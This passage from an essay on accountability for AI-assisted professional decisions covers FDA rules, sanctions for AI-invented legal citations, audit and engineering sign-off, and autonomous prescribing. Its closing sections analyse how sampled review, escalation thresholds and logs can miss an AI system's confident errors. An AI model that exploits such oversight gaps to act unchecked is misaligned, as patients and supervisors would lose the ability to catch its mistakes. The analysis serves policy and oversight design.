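The FDA explained how it applies this test in guidance it updated in January 2026. Suppose a program recommends Newdrug for a migraine patient. A doctor could work through the basis and reach a separate conclusion if the program shows which symptoms and earlier treatments it used, cites the studies and notes what information was missing, but not if it shows only "Newdrug, 83%." Urgency also counts against a program, because a doctor who must act within minutes may have no time to study the basis. The 2026 guidance is more lenient than before toward programs that offer just one recommendation, as the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they pass the rest of the test.

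The Stockholm bleeding detectors could never qualify, however good their explanations, because they analyze images. A text-based program that passes the test needs no FDA clearance, so the doctor's ability to check its advice takes the place of a regulator's check. But the test covers only whether the software is meant to let doctors check the advice, not whether they do. A program still passes if most doctors accept its recommendations without opening the explanation, and in that case perhaps nobody has examined its advice.

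### One denial and five rules

What a rule requires of a human depends heavily on its verb, as an invented insurance denial shows. A patient has survived a brain bleed after a fall, and the treating doctor asks the insurer to pay for three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation. The insurer's software drafts a denial because the patient can walk without help. On page 14 of the records, a therapist has written that the patient lives alone and keeps leaving the stove on. The insurer's physician opens the draft and clicks "deny" after four seconds, without opening the records.

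The FDA would probably have no authority here, because the Cures Act also exempts administrative software. But each rule's wording can be applied to the same click.

| If the rule were that... | The physician would have to | Would the click be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| a physician decides after considering the request, history and circumstances (California) | Study this patient's case and reach a decision | No, but the file might not show it |
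| a professional reviews and approves the draft (Illinois, for treatment plans) | Read the draft and agree to it | Possibly |
| a physician reviews every output (WMA) | Look at the draft before it takes effect | Possibly |
| competent people can oversee the system (EU) | Be able to notice and override bad denials | This denial might not need a click at all |
| a professional is able to review the basis (FDA) | Have access to the basis | Yes, if the software displayed it |

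California's rule is the strongest because it specifies what the physician must consider. A physician who clicks to deny a request without considering those things breaks the rule. Yet the insurer's file would show that a licensed physician denied the request at 10:42, just as it would after twenty minutes of careful reading. Unless someone checks how long the file was open, or which pages the physician viewed, the insurer will appear to have complied.

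Something similar has happened without advanced AI. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, using a program that matched diagnoses with approved procedures. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster and said it applied only after patients had received care.

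Regulators could require insurers to log what each reviewer opened and for how long. This would expose the four-second denial, although a reviewer could get around it by leaving a file open without reading it. Doctors may also resist. The WMA wants strict limits on data about how clinicians work, and opposes repurposing it to penalize them or set unrealistic quotas. That concern is fair in a hospital, where managers could use the same logs to make doctors read faster, but the limits would also protect an insurer's physician who doesn't read the files at all.

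Checking the decisions themselves may work better. California already lets patients take many denials to independent doctors, whose ruling binds the insurer. A regulator could take a random sample of AI-assisted denials, including those patients never appealed, and have independent doctors decide them again from the full records. If these doctors often disagreed with the insurer, it would have to explain what its own physicians had reviewed.

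## How do law, auditing and engineering handle the same question?

Courts have already punished many lawyers for careless use of AI, largely because the carelessness is easy to prove. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can't have read it, so the citation proves that nobody checked. By contrast, a regulator who wants to know whether an insurer's physician read a file has to study the logs or decide the case again.

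### What lawyers owe when they use AI

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular AI tool can and can't do, though they don't have to become AI experts. The duty of candor forbids misleading a court, so they must check citations and arguments before filing them and correct any false statement they have already made. Under the duty of supervision, the lawyers who run a firm must set clear policies on AI, train people to follow them, and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff comply.

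How much a lawyer must check to be competent depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. This rule is more practical than the medical federation's demand for human judgment on "any output," but a small test is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A tool that gets one summary in twenty wrong has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 50 contracts.

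Courts don't allow sampling in what lawyers file. The lawyer has to read every authority cited.

### From New York to London

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief because the first lawyer wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court. Neither the airline's lawyers nor Judge Kevin Castel could find several of the cases cited in the brief, and Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. The lawyer who had done the research went back to ChatGPT for the text, and Castel described the legal analysis in one of the resulting "opinions" as gibberish.

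In June 2023 Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a single $5,000 penalty. The lawyer who signed was at fault because he had read none of the cases. The firm was liable because Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Castel also wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when the airline first challenged them.

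In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two unrelated cases together, England's High Court of Justice looked more closely at who else should answer. In the first case, a homeless man was suing a London council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, drafted and signed a claim citing five nonexistent cases. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the law centre representing the man sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors."

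The barrister and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000. The court also referred the barrister and the solicitor in charge at the law centre to their regulators. It found that the solicitor had responded inadequately to the council's warning. It cleared the paralegal who had sent the reply, because she had passed every question to her supervisors and followed their instructions. The barrister denied using AI. The judges thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would have been contempt of court, but they chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the people who had trained and supervised her might also be at fault.

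In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank did his own legal research with AI, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that don't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The client apologized and faced no penalty. The solicitor was referred to his regulator, because a lawyer can't rely on a client to get the law right.

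The judges found that there was already plenty of guidance on AI but that publishing it hadn't been enough. They warned that courts at future hearings of this kind would ask what managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had done to make sure their lawyers followed it. American medical boards can't ask the head of a hospital the equivalent question.

### The sanctions of 2026

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

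Most of these decisions probably don't concern lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on Willison's weblog, found in October 2025 that most of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so we can't tell from the count whether lawyers are getting more careless or just using AI more.

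The penalties have become heavier, especially for lawyers who try to hide what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) concerned a California immigration firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs. One lawyer reviewed and signed them without checking the citations, and another argued the case. When two of the cited cases turned out not to exist, the signer told the court that these were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names that didn't support his points. At the hearing, the second lawyer told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

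Each lawyer had to pay $2,500, lost the right to practice before the court for six months and must disclose any AI use in filings there for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The judges said the sanctions were severe because of the repeated lack of candor. Using AI wasn't itself an offense. Lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing," and it generally makes no difference whether a false citation came from software or from a person. The firm's ban on AI was no excuse, because whoever signed the filing vouched for its contents, however the staff had produced them.

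In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then barred the signer from practicing before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security for the same six months, a serious penalty for someone whose firm mostly handles immigration.

Five days after the Ninth Circuit's order, Judge Sharion Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had drafted filings with AI without checking its output, and a local colleague's electronic signature went on filings the colleague hadn't read. Aycock held that the drafters bore more responsibility but that all four had violated Rule 11. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and the drafters $2,500 and $3,500, and barred the drafters from the district for two years (The Law Reporters, *Judge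 Disqualifies Legal Teams After AI Use Leads to Fake Case Citations*). She also removed all four from the case (ABA Journal, *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*), so both clients had to find new lawyers.

| Case | Whoever drafted | Whoever signed or filed | Others involved | Firm or employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | Shared a $5,000 penalty | Shared the same penalty | | Shared the same penalty |
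| *Ayinde*, 2025 | Barrister: £2,000 and referral to her regulator | The same barrister | Supervising solicitor: referral; paralegal: cleared | Law centre: £2,000 |
| The Qatari bank case, 2025 | Client: no penalty | Solicitor: referral | | Criticized |
| *Lnu*, 2026 | Unlicensed staff: no penalty | $2,500 and six months' suspension | Lawyer who argued the case: the same | No penalty |
| *Withers*, 2026 | $2,500 and $3,500, two-year bans, removal | Local lawyers: $1,000 each and removal | | None reported |

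Judges disagree about how to treat someone who signs a document without reading it. In Delaware in November 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a filing that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Taking responsibility evidently helped him. But a lawyer who gets a document too late to read it can refuse to sign, and sparing him weakens the meaning of a signature.

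Firms mostly avoid punishment if they can show that they warned their staff. An Alabama federal judge disqualified three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow who had signed off on a motion with false citations (Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025)). The firm had repeatedly warned about AI and had controls in place. The judge treated this as a reason to punish the lawyers more severely, and she did not sanction the firm.

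Some lawyers have lost the right to practice, at least temporarily or before a particular court. An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT, possibly the first Canadian suspension connected with AI (Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*). A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-filled submission (So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

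On November 24, the Ohio Supreme Court imposed what looks like the harshest penalty of all, indefinitely suspending a Cleveland lawyer only partly over her use of AI. She had cited four invented cases and admitted it only when a judge questioned her. But the complaint covered five client matters, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that clients in a roofing dispute had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

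It isn't clear that any of this deters people. One of the two Mississippi drafters attended her sanctions hearing on January 20, 2026. In March, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, she filed two more documents that cited nonexistent cases and statutes.

### Auditors and the tools their firms approve

Auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are reliable. One person, the engagement partner, leads each audit. Under the international standard that the UK follows, this partner takes overall responsibility for quality and must be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether its important conclusions are right. The standard's guidance lists automation bias among the things that can distort an audit team's judgment.

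In the UK the partner signs the audit report by name on behalf of the firm. In the United States the firm signs, and a separate public filing names the partner.

In July 2024, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), published what audit firms had told it about their use of generative AI. Firms were using it mostly for administration and research. They said that staff remained responsible for work they did with AI and that supervisors should review it as closely as any other work. The PCAOB also amended its standards that year to spell out what auditors must do when they use software to analyze a client's electronic records, including checking that the records are reliable. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies the 2026 audit will be the first they cover.

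The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its first guidance on AI in auditing in June 2025. The guidance explains how firms might document their AI tools but adds no new requirements. At the same time, the FRC published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before auditors could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality afterwards.

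An audit engagement partner may know that the firm approved a program without knowing how often it is wrong. Suppose the program flags 200 of two million payments as suspicious. The team can investigate all 200, but the partner also relies on the program having been right about the other 1,999,800. Radiologists who use triage software are in much the same position, although in Stockholm someone later counted the misses.

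### A consulting report that nobody had to sign

Large audit firms also sell advice, usually without a licensed professional signing it. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the country's employment department on a computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited academic works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

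Deloitte replaced the report that October with a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. It also agreed to refund the last installment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The London barrister tried this defense too. She argued that her legal points were sound even if the cases she cited weren't genuine, and compared the claim to a tin with the wrong label but the right product inside. The High Court of Justice answered that this "entirely misses the point." A reader needs genuine sources to check whether the conclusion is right. Deloitte's recommendations may have been good, but the government had paid for an independent review partly so that it wouldn't have to take them on trust.

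The outcome also shows that responsibility works differently without a license. The firm was held responsible and paid, and no named individual publicly faced discipline. In the legal cases, responsibility usually fell on named individuals rather than their firms.

### Engineers have to direct the work

American engineers put a personal seal on drawings for bridges, buildings and water systems. They may seal only work done under their "responsible charge," which the model law for state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers says this means being actively engaged in the work from conception to completion. In its view, an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them isn't in responsible charge, however careful the review.

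The rules for an engineer's seal are stricter than those for a lawyer's signature. In the Ninth Circuit's view, a lawyer could file a brief written by a subordinate or a machine, provided the lawyer had first read everything it cited. An engineer who received a complete AI-generated design and checked it thoroughly might still be breaking the rules by sealing it.

The collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981 helps to explain engineering's strictness about responsibility. In the original drawings, both walkways hung from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one on separate rods, which doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether those connections could hold. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel opened and killed 114 people.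 Although the engineers could leave the drawing to the fabricator, they remained responsible for the design. Missouri revoked two engineers' licenses and the engineering firm's authority to practice, and a state appeals court upheld this.

The NSPE's ethics board applied the same reasoning to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination and checked the report thoroughly. He then used AI drafting tools to produce design plans, which he reviewed only at a high level. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. The board did not object in principle to either use of AI, but concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise holds that AI can't be accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgment.

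Neither body says exactly how much an engineer must do before the software starts. An engineer who sets the loads, materials and safety margins before the program compares a thousand possible beams has plausibly directed the work, while one who types "design a footbridge" and checks the result probably has not. Most real uses will fall between these, and state boards will have to decide those cases.

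### How medicine compares

| | How cheaply can someone check the output? | How soon do errors surface? | Who is harmed? | Does the firm answer too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Minutes to see whether a case exists, longer to see what it supports | Often within weeks | Clients, opponents and courts | Sometimes |
| Auditing | Cheaply for one payment, expensively for a whole company | Often after years, when a company fails | Investors, lenders and workers | Usually |
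| Engineering | Hours or days of recalculation | At plan review, or years after construction | The public | Often |
| Medicine | For a scan, about the cost of reading it without AI | Within hours, after years or never | Patients | In lawsuits, often; before a medical board, no |

Medicine differs most from law in how much work it takes to check an AI's output. Anyone can look up an English judgment for free on the National Archives website. A radiologist has no equivalent record to consult and can properly check an AI report of a brain bleed only by reading the scan, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

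Law's advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because AI also cites real cases for claims they don't support, and catching that takes close reading, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out. The judges cited research in which two specialist legal tools gave false or misleading answers to 17% and 33% of test questions in 2024. Newer tools may well do better, but as they invent fewer cases, the remaining errors will be more like those in medicine.

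Lawyers also have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes. In Ohio, the city of Cleveland reported the invented cases about two weeks after the brief. But the government's lawyers didn't flag the fake citations in *Lnu*, and in *Withers* neither side appears to have noticed the other's before the judge did. Patients have no opponent checking their scans, and if a patient dies of a cancer that software missed, the family may never suspect it. It is hard to compare how often the two professions go wrong, because invented cases are much easier to prove and count than missed cancers.

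The harm in law can often be undone, since a judge can usually allow a corrected brief, whereas a missed bleed can cause permanent brain damage. The immigrants in *Lnu* won their appeal despite the brief, and the homeless man in London got his housing. Other clients have fared worse. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction for one lawyer's false AI citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In an appeal against a murder conviction in New Mexico, a lawyer filed police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

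Auditing has the clearest arrangement for holding firms responsible. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the FRC fined its auditor, KPMG, £21 million. It also fined the engagement partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. The case did not involve AI, but the FRC, unlike any American medical board, could punish both the partner who signed and the firm that trained him, chose his tools and set his deadlines.

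*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that which work professionals will hand over depends on how much it costs to verify the output and whether responsibility for it can move to somebody else. Where checking costs little and responsibility can move, as with extracting data from documents, a firm can leave the task to an outside AI service. Where either condition fails, the firm will keep the review and sign-off, even if the technology makes it easy to separate them from the rest of the work. The argument is theoretical, and the paper illustrates it without testing it, but it fits these professions fairly well. For example, a lawyer can safely let a program confirm that a cited case exists but still has to answer for the argument.

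A reading of a head CT takes a lot of work to verify, and the radiologist can't pass on responsibility for the report, so on this theory the radiologist should keep control of the whole reading. Medicine is instead moving toward AI drafts that a radiologist edits and signs. This is closer to the rule for lawyers than to the rule for engineers, but a radiologist can't check a draft as easily as a lawyer can. Under a rule like the engineers' responsible charge, a radiologist who started from the AI's draft might not be allowed to sign it. Reading the scan before opening the draft would probably satisfy the rule, but it would save much less of the radiologist's time.

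## Who answers when no clinician reviews each decision?

Lawyers, auditors and engineers disagree about how much checking a signature requires, but somebody still signs every brief, audit report and drawing. Results from autonomous AI take effect before any professional has looked at the individual case. If a patient is harmed, there is no doctor who signed off on the result and can explain why.

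*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) draws an important safety boundary between software that suggests an action and software that carries it out. Software that carries out actions might update a medication list or ask an insurer to approve a treatment while a human nominally supervises. Most academic medical centers wrote their rules for software that only gives advice.

A supervisor can still control such a program by checking a sample of its finished decisions or by setting a confidence threshold it must meet before it acts. Below that threshold, the program stops and escalates the case to a clinician. Responsibility then depends less on how well someone judged one patient and more on how well someone chose these settings, perhaps a year before the patient arrived.

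### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage in ordinary clinics. An employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in twelve months. Nobody at the clinic has to read the photographs, and most primary care doctors couldn't do it reliably.

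In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the software flagged 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. If a clinic screened 1,000 people and 100 had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of those 100, so about one in 65 of the patients it cleared would need a specialist.

The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's performance. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, and two co-authors explained the reasoning in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020). They argued that the maker should be liable for harm from the software's diagnoses when a clinic uses it properly and for its authorized purpose. They thought it wrong to leave full liability with clinicians who use the software for a decision they wouldn't be comfortable making themselves.

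The AMA adopted a similar principle in 2019, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026). Under this principle, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis," carry appropriate insurance and put this in their agreements with users. HeartWise's license did the opposite by leaving final decisions to the doctors.

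The word "directly" leaves the clinic responsible for a good deal. The clinic would normally have to answer if an employee screened somebody the software wasn't meant for, or if nobody arranged an appointment after a positive result. Even though the company accepts liability, it wouldn't necessarily have to pay every patient whose disease the software missed, since it could argue that those 13 misses were within its published error rate.

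Another AMA policy is a poor fit for this software. It calls for a "qualified human," defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, to be generally able to intervene in medical decisions. Few primary care doctors would meet that definition for retinal photographs, and moving the test to a primary care clinic would have little point if an eye specialist had to be involved each time. The policy allows for a "few exceptions," and eye screening is presumably one of them.

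Because the software looks for only one disease in one kind of photograph, and a trial has measured how often it is wrong, an insurer can estimate what its mistakes will cost.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing prescriptions is a broader task. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing a program that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

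When the pilot began in January 2026, Politico reported that the program retrieves the patient's medication history and asks the questions a doctor would ask before renewing a drug. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the program can handle renewals in that class by itself.

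Normally only a licensed professional may prescribe. Utah could make an exception because a 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign temporary agreements that relax state rules for companies testing AI. Such an agreement limits what the state will punish, but it doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient. Doctronic's malpractice insurance could cover a patient's claim. But according to Tanner, Brian Anderson said in October that Utah was considering shared liability, so the division of liability doesn't seem to be final.

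The early review by doctors is a sensible precaution, but checking 250 cases can miss rare mistakes. A program that got one renewal in 200 wrong would have about a 29% chance of handling all 250 without an error. Some mistakes, such as missing a dangerous combination of drugs, could be rarer than that and still kill someone.

Doctronic also gave the state a comparison from 500 urgent care cases, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan 99.2% of the time. That is encouraging, but the AI and the doctors could have agreed on a wrong plan. Urgent care patients also have new problems, while a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient.

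LaRocco and colleagues noted that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. They knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, and it wasn't Utah's. In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous complication of transplants, and doctors could veto the prescription.

When the pilot began, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input posed serious risks to patients and physicians. One clinician in LaRocco and colleagues' survey objected more specifically that doctors learn from renewal requests how often a patient is coming in and whether they are due for a visit, so a doctor who never sees the requests may lose track of the patient. This could happen even if every renewal were correct. Doctronic could reduce the problem by notifying the patient's own doctor of each renewal, though that would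 give the doctor one more message to read.

### What prescribers think

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and 86% used AI at work.

Few of them wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is close to what Utah is testing. No more than about 5% supported new prescriptions or renewals of high-risk drugs.

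The survey then described a program that escalates a case whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if the program's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a program handles 1,000 renewals and is 99.5% likely to be right on 900 of them and 90% likely on the other 100. It should make about 15 mistakes. Escalating the 100 harder cases would give doctors a chance to catch about ten of them. If the program were overconfident and reported 99% for the harder cases, it might escalate none of those cases.

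About two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation. But the question had no option for people who would not permit it at all, so this group probably includes many who would object even with calibrated escalation. Respondents also rated a program with badly calibrated escalation as less safe than one with no escalation, perhaps because they thought it would give doctors false reassurance. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the escalation threshold.

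Doctors want to see different things after an escalation, depending on why the program was uncertain. If several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't favor one, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with the program's confidence in each. If the training data included few patients like this one, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. The distinction is sensible, because a recommendation based on too few similar patients could mislead a busy doctor.

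LaRocco and colleagues also gave clinicians four scenarios in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

| The AI's confidence | Did it state its confidence and escalate? | What the clinician did | How the ratings changed |
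|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Never saw the case | Organizations rated well above individuals |
| High | No | Never saw the case | The same, with 0.29 points more for the AI company than at low confidence |
| Low | Yes | Agreed and recorded why | Organizations still rated higher, but by less |
| High | Yes | Agreed and recorded why | 0.16 points less for the clinician than at low confidence |

The company got more blame when the program had been confident. This is a little surprising, because it seems easier to stop a program from prescribing when it is unsure. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that respondents saw confident mistakes as a severe flaw in the system's design.

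They conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI is open about its uncertainty. Their scenarios can't quite show this, because the clinician who received the AI's confidence level also reviewed the case and agreed with the prescription. Most people would hold someone more responsible for a decision they had approved.

Another weakness of the comparison between organizations and individuals is that the score for individuals averages the clinician with the patient, who received the lowest rating in every scenario. Organizations could therefore score higher than individuals even if respondents blamed the clinician more than anyone else. The respondents also had a stake in the answer. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

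The patient's rating was low even though the patient had agreed to the use of AI. Agreeing to a treatment doesn't usually excuse whoever provides it badly, and failing to inform a patient can be a separate wrong. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hospital that removed a growth near a patient's eye. The treatment was appropriate, but the court found against the hospital for not disclosing the risk of a particular muscle injury. If software renews a prescription by itself, somebody still has to tell the patient that no doctor will review the renewal.

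LaRocco and colleagues believe their safety conditions would remove much of what people normally mean by autonomy, leaving something like a heavily supervised advice tool. Whether they would depends on the threshold for escalating a case to a doctor. A program that escalates half its cases is a tool for doctors, but one that escalates 2% still makes nearly all the decisions.

### Should AI have its own authorization?

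Some proposals would let AI practice without borrowing a doctor's license. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has written a model bill for states, the AI Medical Services Act, which Tyroch describes as legislation for an autonomous AI "provider." In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The AI would need authorization under state law as well as approval, clearance or authorization from the FDA. (LaRocco and colleagues describe either one as enough, but the bill requires both.)

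One good argument for such laws is that many patients struggle to get an appointment, and running out of a blood pressure drug can be more dangerous than having software renew it. Another is that an authorization could give regulators some power over the company, which medical boards lack. The state could require insurance, error reports and random audits, and could suspend the authorization if the program did badly. LaRocco and colleagues cite Gilbert, Dai and Mathias (2025), who argue that autonomous prescribing isn't inherently a problem if it is safe, effective and serves patients' interests.

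A state could authorize the software without treating it as a person. Zhang, who rejects legal status for AI, would sort medical AI into four levels by how much it decides and match the rules on informing patients and on liability to each level. The state could do something similar and name the company as the party that answers for the outcome.

The first objection is the lack of evidence. A 2023 review of AI for medication in primary care, cited by LaRocco and colleagues, found no studies of highly autonomous systems. Most of the assistive systems it covered reduced preventable errors, but they had a clinician to catch their mistakes. Gilbert and his co-authors also pointed out that Congress was considering the bill while the government was making cuts at the FDA, which would have to evaluate these products.

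Scale is another concern, because a doctor who favors one company's drugs affects a few thousand patients at most, while a program with the same slight bias could affect millions. LaRocco and colleagues warn that developers of cleared systems would in effect become large-scale prescribers with commercial ties to the drug industry. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a program if a million people relied on it for their next prescription.

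The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, and in a resolution Tyroch asked it to draft laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Such laws would protect patients from bad programs but also keep good ones from people who can't get an appointment. A narrow, temporary authorization for low-risk renewals seems better than a ban, provided the company has to publish its errors. H.R. 238 is a poor model because it defines what may count as a practitioner without specifying who pays when the practitioner is wrong.

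### The AMA's conditions for AI agents

In October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Under the framework, an agent needs evidence behind it before it performs a clinical function, and must keep performing well afterwards (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework uses four questions, which cover the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable for its actions. The questions are meant to guide decisions about liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026).

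Asking about tasks and situations separately is useful because renewing a blood pressure drug carries a different risk for a stable patient than for someone who has just left the hospital, even though the software does the same thing. Agents also create risks that a diagnostic program doesn't. Vaidya notes that because agents complete several steps without a human, a wrong decision can cause significant harm before a clinician can intervene. Hospitals told Anderson they were also worried that agents could act outside protected systems and expose patients' private information.

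The framework is hard to reconcile with the policy the AMA adopted in June that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. If agents can earn clinical authority, some of them may eventually make decisions. The AMA could reply that a physician would still oversee the agent, but that reply depends on what oversight means when the physician sees very few cases.

### Supervising one case in a hundred

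Suppose a program renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor reviews 100 of them at random. If the program makes a harmful mistake in one renewal in 500, it will harm about 20 patients that month, and the doctor has an 82% chance of seeing none of those mistakes. If the error rate doubles, the doctor still has a 67% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, the doctor would have to review about 1,500 renewals without finding a mistake, which would take 15 months.

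Random samples therefore need help from other methods.

| Method | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Ordinary decisions, including confident ones | Rare mistakes |
| Escalation | Cases in which the program was unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Monthly totals | Sudden changes, such as a fall in escalations | Mistakes the program has made from the start |
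| Review of patients' outcomes | Harm that somebody noticed | Slow harm, or harm nobody connected with the AI |

A supervisor who reads only escalated cases may get a misleading picture of the program, because its most dangerous mistakes could be ones it made with high confidence and so didn't escalate. Reviewing outcomes would help find those mistakes. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in April proposed regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences. That might work in a small practice, but with 10,000 renewals a month, the doctors could discuss only a sample of the patients.

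In many US states, physicians already supervise nurse practitioners or physician assistants without seeing most of their work, partly by reviewing some of their charts. But a nurse practitioner also has a license, and can lose it for a mistake in a chart the physician never opened. If software handles the cases a doctor doesn't review, only the doctor's license is at risk for decisions the doctor neither made nor saw, unless the company holds an authorization that the state can suspend.

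Like the supervisor who samples head scans, this doctor can answer for the supervision, but hardly for any one of the 9,900 renewals that nobody reviewed. A licensing board could ask how the doctor chose the sample, whether it was large enough for the risk, and what happened after a mistake turned up. It could discipline a doctor who ignored repeated bad renewals, or who let a program use their name and never looked at its results.

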